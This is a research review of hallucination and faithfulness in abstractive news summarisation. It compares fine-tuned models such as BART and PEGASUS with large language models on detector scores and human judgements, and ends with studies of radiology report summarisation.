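Many of these methods use detectors both to guide the model and to measure its improvement, which can make progress look greater than it is. If a detector's scores were pure noise, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 summaries would still raise the average score by about 1.8 standard deviations, without making the summaries more faithful. Training has the same weakness, since a model can learn whatever a detector rewards, even if that isn't faithfulness.

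CaPE's results on XSum show how gains can shrink when the test is less closely related to the training:

| Test | Used to choose the training data? | Ordinary BART | CaPE | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which DAE found no error | Yes | 34.75 | 40.55 | 17% |
| Entities that appear in the article | Yes | 63.82 | 68.24 | 7% |
| QAFactEval | No | 2.104 | 2.205 | 5% |
| QuestEval | No | 36.54 | 37.22 | 2% |
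| Entailment classifier | No | 22.70 | 23.10 | 2% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the scales differ, but the largest gains are on the measures used to develop the model. The human comparison, with 19 better and 14 worse, is consistent with the results in the lower rows.

Testing with a different detector helps only if that detector makes different mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained with SummaC-Conv and tested with AlignScore, but both split the texts into pieces and look for entailment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their improvement may come from the similarity between the scores they used for selection and for testing. Soetedjo and colleagues left out the results of whichever detector had checked the candidates against the article, but they still report gains on the entailment-based score for agreement between summaries, which has a 75% weight in the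 selection. Cao, Dong and Cheung's reward for true entities has the same problem.

A convincing test would combine human judgements with a measure of copying. Among the methods here, only those that Ladhak and colleagues compared have been tested with both.

### The methods compared

The table gives the result closest to a human judgement where one exists. A dash means no figure is available for the same test.

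| Method | Data and model | Change in faithfulness | Cost | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate filtering of references | XSum, small BART | DAE score 0.420 → 0.447 | ROUGE-2 21.8 → 21.5 | Detector |
| Loss truncation by example | Gigaword, BART | 83.3% → 87.2% "faithful" verdicts | Coverage 76% → 80% | People |
| Loss truncation by token | XSum, BART | Fewer faulty sentences (chart only) | Little change in ROUGE or copying | Detector |
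| Contrastive training (CLIFF) | BBC articles from 2020 to 2022, PEGASUS | Outdated information 39.8% → 25.0% | – | People |
| Combining parameters (CaPE) | XSum, BART | 19 summaries better, 14 worse, 67 unchanged | ROUGE-1 45.3 → 45.1 | People |
| Preference learning | XSum, BART | AlignScore 61.9 → 86.6 | ROUGE-L 36.4 → 33.9, fewer details | Detector |
| Penalty on common words when uncertain | XSum, BART | One score slightly up, another slightly down | No change in ROUGE-L | Detectors |
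| Selection by entailment | XSum, four older systems | 26.9% → 31.5% faithful | ROUGE-1 38.4 → 35.9 | People |
| Selecting the least copied faithful summary | Gigaword, four versions of BART | 83.3% → 84.2% "faithful" verdicts | Four summaries per article, but coverage 76% → 65% | People |
| Minimum Bayes risk (ConSUM) | CNN/DailyMail, BART | Rating 4.79 → 4.87 out of 5 | 1,024 comparisons per article | People |
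| Selecting sentences | CNN/DailyMail, BART and Llama | Rating 4.03 → 4.47 out of 5 | BART's ROUGE-1 44.1 → 39.2, slightly less coherent | People |
| Correction trained on clean references | XSum, BART | 34.8% → 40.1% without a DAE error | ROUGE-1 45.3 → 43.8, twice the time | Detector |

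## How do these models compare with large language models, and where are they still used?

A large language model can summarise an article when given an instruction such as "Summarize the above article in 3 sentences", without fine-tuning on pairs of articles and summaries. In 2022 and 2023, human judges preferred such summaries to those of the best fine-tuned models, although their ROUGE scores were lower. Large language models are clearly more faithful to the article than PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum, and probably more faithful than BART fine-tuned on the same dataset. The evidence is mixed on whether they are more faithful than the versions fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail.

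### Readers preferred GPT-3

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, collected 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. All dated from March to June 2022, because GPT-3 might have trained on older ones. They compared three systems:

- text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
- BRIO, which adds a further stage of training to BART (for CNN/DailyMail) and PEGASUS (for XSum) and had the best published scores on both datasets.
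- T0, a version of T5 trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, including news summarisation.

Three crowd workers per article chose the best and the worst summary. They received no definition of quality, and they could pick more than one. These are the majority verdicts:

| | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
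| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

Preferences varied between workers, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Workers who rejected BRIO on the BBC articles often cited misleading or incorrect information.

Goyal and colleagues also replaced BRIO's unusable summaries by hand, so its results were better than an ordinary user would have had. BRIO had been trained on XSum articles, which lack their opening sentence, and about 30% of its summaries of complete articles were useless. One read "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The team either chose another result from the beam search or deleted the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again.

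ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On 500 articles from XSum's test set, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-1 of 28.8, compared with 48.0 for PEGASUS and 49.7 for BRIO. The gap was smaller on CNN articles, where GPT-3 scored 31.9, PEGASUS 34.9 and BRIO 38.5.

### What the poor references had hidden

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to judge faithfulness separately. (This group, from Stanford and Columbia, did not develop PEGASUS.) Three crowd workers judged each system's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. The table gives the average share of "faithful" verdicts, and the parameter counts for the instruction-trained models are estimates:

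| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no instruction training | 76% | 80% |
| Instruct Davinci, 175 billion | 99% | 97% |
| Instruct Curie, 6.7 billion | 97% | 96% |
| Instruct Ada, 350 million | 88% | 81% |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 57% |
| BRIO | 94% | 58% |
| Reference summaries | 84% | 37% |

PEGASUS was only two points behind the best language model on CNN/DailyMail, but 40 points behind on XSum. Even Instruct Ada, which is probably smaller than BART, did much better than PEGASUS on XSum, so size alone does not explain the language models' advantage.

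Instruct Davinci's share of "faithful" verdicts on XSum fell from 97% to 77% when its prompt included five XSum articles with their reference summaries as examples. The model's parameters had not changed. This is stronger evidence that bad references cause hallucination than the experiments with filtered training data, because people judged the summaries.

The references also distorted the scoring. Across the systems tested on XSum, the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful. Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarise some of the same articles in about 50 words each. With these summaries as the references, the correlation became positive.

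The references also made human writers look worse than they are. Judges preferred the freelancers and Instruct Davinci about equally often, even though the model copied far more. Its copied fragments had an average density of 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 for the freelancers.

In the 2026 human evaluation by Soetedjo and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries averaged 3.32 out of 5 for informativeness, while ordinary BART summaries averaged 4.19. Some researchers now replace such references with summaries written by language models, as in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025). This probably improves the scoring, but it may also favour systems that write like the model that produced the references.

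Goyal et al. and Zhang et al. both acknowledge that a model fine-tuned on better summaries might match or beat GPT-3. Their experiments compare training data as much as types of network.

### BART beside the models of 2026

More recent comparisons rely on detectors. Wang and colleagues ran BART and three fairly small language models on the same CNN/DailyMail articles. Higher scores are better:

| Detector | BART | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) | Gemma 4 (E4B) |
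|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 95.0 | 76.0 | 56.8 | 69.5 |
| AlignScore | 91.6 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 71.3 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 46.8 | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| FactKB | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 89.6 |
| FaithLens | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 75.8 |

BART does much better than Llama and Qwen on three detectors and about as well on the other two. Scores for Qwen differ so much between detectors (56.8 on one and 98.7 on another) that the detectors can't all be measuring the same thing.

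Copying probably accounts for much of BART's lead. By the index that Katwe and colleagues use, 47 of 50 BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles rephrased less than 80% as much as the reference summaries did. Detectors tend to give copied text higher scores. In the GPT-3 study, the detector DAE scored PEGASUS at 0.82 and GPT-3 at only 0.67 on CNN articles, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found an error when they read GPT-3's summaries themselves. So while the table is good evidence that BART's copied summaries are faithful to their sources, the language models' lower scores are weak evidence that their summaries are unfaithful.

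On Multi-News, where PRIMERA replaced BART, the lead disappeared. PRIMERA scored 63.1 on MiniCheck, and the three language models scored between 48.4 and 66.8.

Soetedjo and colleagues included XSum, where fine-tuned models can't rely on copying. They averaged the results of BART, PEGASUS and T5, using a varied form of beam search, and compared them with Llama 3. On the detector FENICE, the fine-tuned models scored 54.7 and Llama scored 88.0, but on FIZZ they scored 25.1 and Llama scored 22.1. FIZZ splits a summary into many more separate claims than FENICE does, and Llama's summaries were over 100 tokens long, compared with about 30 for the fine-tuned models. FENICE's result is more believable because it agrees with the human judgements of 2023.

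### How often language models are wrong now

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported spans in summaries that open models wrote from a prompt. GPT-4o found at least one such span in 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 25% of its summaries of XSum articles. Human annotators had earlier found errors in about 25% and 67% of BART's summaries, respectively. The rates are not strictly comparable because the judges differ, but the gap between the two datasets is much smaller for Llama, which was not imitating XSum's references. Very small language models did badly on both datasets. Llama 3.2 1B, which has more than twice as many parameters as BART, had unsupported spans in 64% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 70% of its XSum summaries.

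For larger models, the broadest recent test uses conversations instead of news. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, gave 28 language models 1,800 conversations, from everyday chats to meetings and medical consultations. The screenplays averaged almost 13,000 tokens, over 12 times what BART can read. A program split each summary into single facts, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checked each fact against the conversation. "Completeness" is the share of the important facts that the summary includes:

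| | Facts supported, all conversations | Facts supported, medical | Facts supported, everyday chats | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 93.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.5% | 93.9% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 96.5% | 93.4% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 92.9% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 50.9% |

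Newer models have since replaced all of these, but their results show that a more complete summary is not necessarily more faithful. GPT-5 included far more of the important facts than the older GPT-4o but was no more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was more complete than DeepSeek-V3 but slightly less faithful.

Summaries in this test contained about 22 facts on average, so an error rate of 3.6% per fact would put at least one error in 55% of summaries if errors were independent (1 − 0.964²² ≈ 0.55). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that share. Some of the 3.6% may also be false alarms, since DeepSeek-V3.2's judgements had a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels.

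Other published hallucination rates count whole summaries. The software company Vectara has run a leaderboard since 2023 that counts a summary as hallucinated if the company's detector scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a newer version, in which a language model judges the summaries using human-annotated examples. Vectara made the change because existing detectors had weaknesses.

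Judging by human evaluations of GPT-3, the invented first names, dates and places typical of XSum-trained models are now much rarer, but smaller distortions still occur. In a chat reproduced by Huang and colleagues, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he tells her to text him the shop's address. A fine-tuned language model wrote that Robert agreed to help "by providing the address of the store". This is an intrinsic error, as when BART wrote that Charlotte Dujardin, not her horse, would retire. The studies classify errors differently, so we can't tell from them how much rarer each type has become.

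### Why anyone still uses the small models

BART has about 406 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 0.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues count any open model with fewer than 15 billion parameters as small, but such a model can be up to 37 times the size of BART.

Benzoni and colleagues chose PEGASUS for hospital data partly for this reason. They argue that large language models need specialised hardware that clinics generally lack. With four graphics cards, they could train all of PEGASUS's parameters for 300 passes through their data in less than a day. A small model can also run on the hospital's own computers, so patients' records don't have to go to an outside company.

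These advantages are shrinking. *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model on 500 radiology reports in under 25 minutes on a single T4, an inexpensive graphics card. It uses LoRA, which, like adapters, trains only a small set of additional parameters. Hospitals can also run open language models locally, so privacy alone is no longer a reason to prefer BART.

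The small models also remain useful in research. Reranking methods such as ConSUM need dozens of summaries for every article, and generating them takes much less compute with BART than with a large model. Huang and colleagues used the detector BARTScore to evaluate summaries by Llama.

### Summarising radiology reports

A radiologist describes a scan in a "findings" section and then writes a short conclusion, the "impression". *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* points out that the impression is often the only part the referring doctor reads closely, so an unsupported statement there can directly affect treatment. The task suits a small encoder-decoder model because the texts are short. In the public Indiana chest X-ray reports that Benzoni and colleagues used, the median findings section has 35 words and the median impression has six.

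Their results are still worrying. After 200 passes through the training data, the general version of PEGASUS gave a normal impression to 86% of the normal reports, and 81% of its normal impressions were correct. About 62 in every 100 reports were normal, so these figures imply that PEGASUS called about 66 of every 100 reports normal, 53 of them correctly. The other 13 were abnormal, which means it wrote that nothing was wrong for about a third of the 38 abnormal reports. The true share may be lower, because Benzoni and colleagues identified normal reports from an incomplete list of phrases, so normal reports with unusual wording would have counted as abnormal.

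Pourgholamali, Patti and Aliberti (2026), in *A Modular Hybrid Transformer Framework for Trustworthy Radiology Report Summarization*, tried to control BART by restricting its input. Their system runs on one consumer graphics card and has three stages:

1. A model based on BERT scores the sentences in the findings and keeps the most relevant.
2. A medical language program removes everything except clinical terms, signs of severity, negations and expressions of doubt.
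3. A fine-tuned BART writes the impression from what is left.

This system's ROUGE-1 was 58.2, compared with 14.0 for the first stage alone. The comparison favours the full system, because the first stage only copies sentences and the target is a few words in a fixed style. Pourgholamali and colleagues report no score for BART without the filters, so the benefit of the extra stages is unknown. They also claim fewer hallucinations but did not measure faithfulness.

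Their own example contains a subtle error. The findings include "No definite consolidation identified", which leaves some room for doubt. (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.) The generated impression reads "No pneumothorax or consolidation", which removes that doubt. Omitting "definite" would barely change the ROUGE score.

T5 has similar problems. *RadTimeline* (2026) reports that in an earlier human evaluation, a fine-tuned clinical version of T5 generally captured the critical findings but sometimes invented details or referred to a medical history that the report did not contain.

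Large language models vary widely at summarisation. In *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, a study of Chinese reports, none of five commercial models produced truncated or repetitive text. HuatuoGPT, an open medical model, produced such text in over 40% of its attempts to summarise PET-CT scan reports.

The newest results concern summaries for patients. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested six models on reports that the researchers had altered by replacing individual terms or deleting the impression. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced highly faithful summaries and rarely hallucinated. The models performed better when the impression was missing than when a term had been changed, because handling a changed term requires preserving fine distinctions and degrees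 of certainty. Even summaries with high faithfulness scores sometimes added information not in the report. The radiologists who rated the summaries agreed least about hallucinations.
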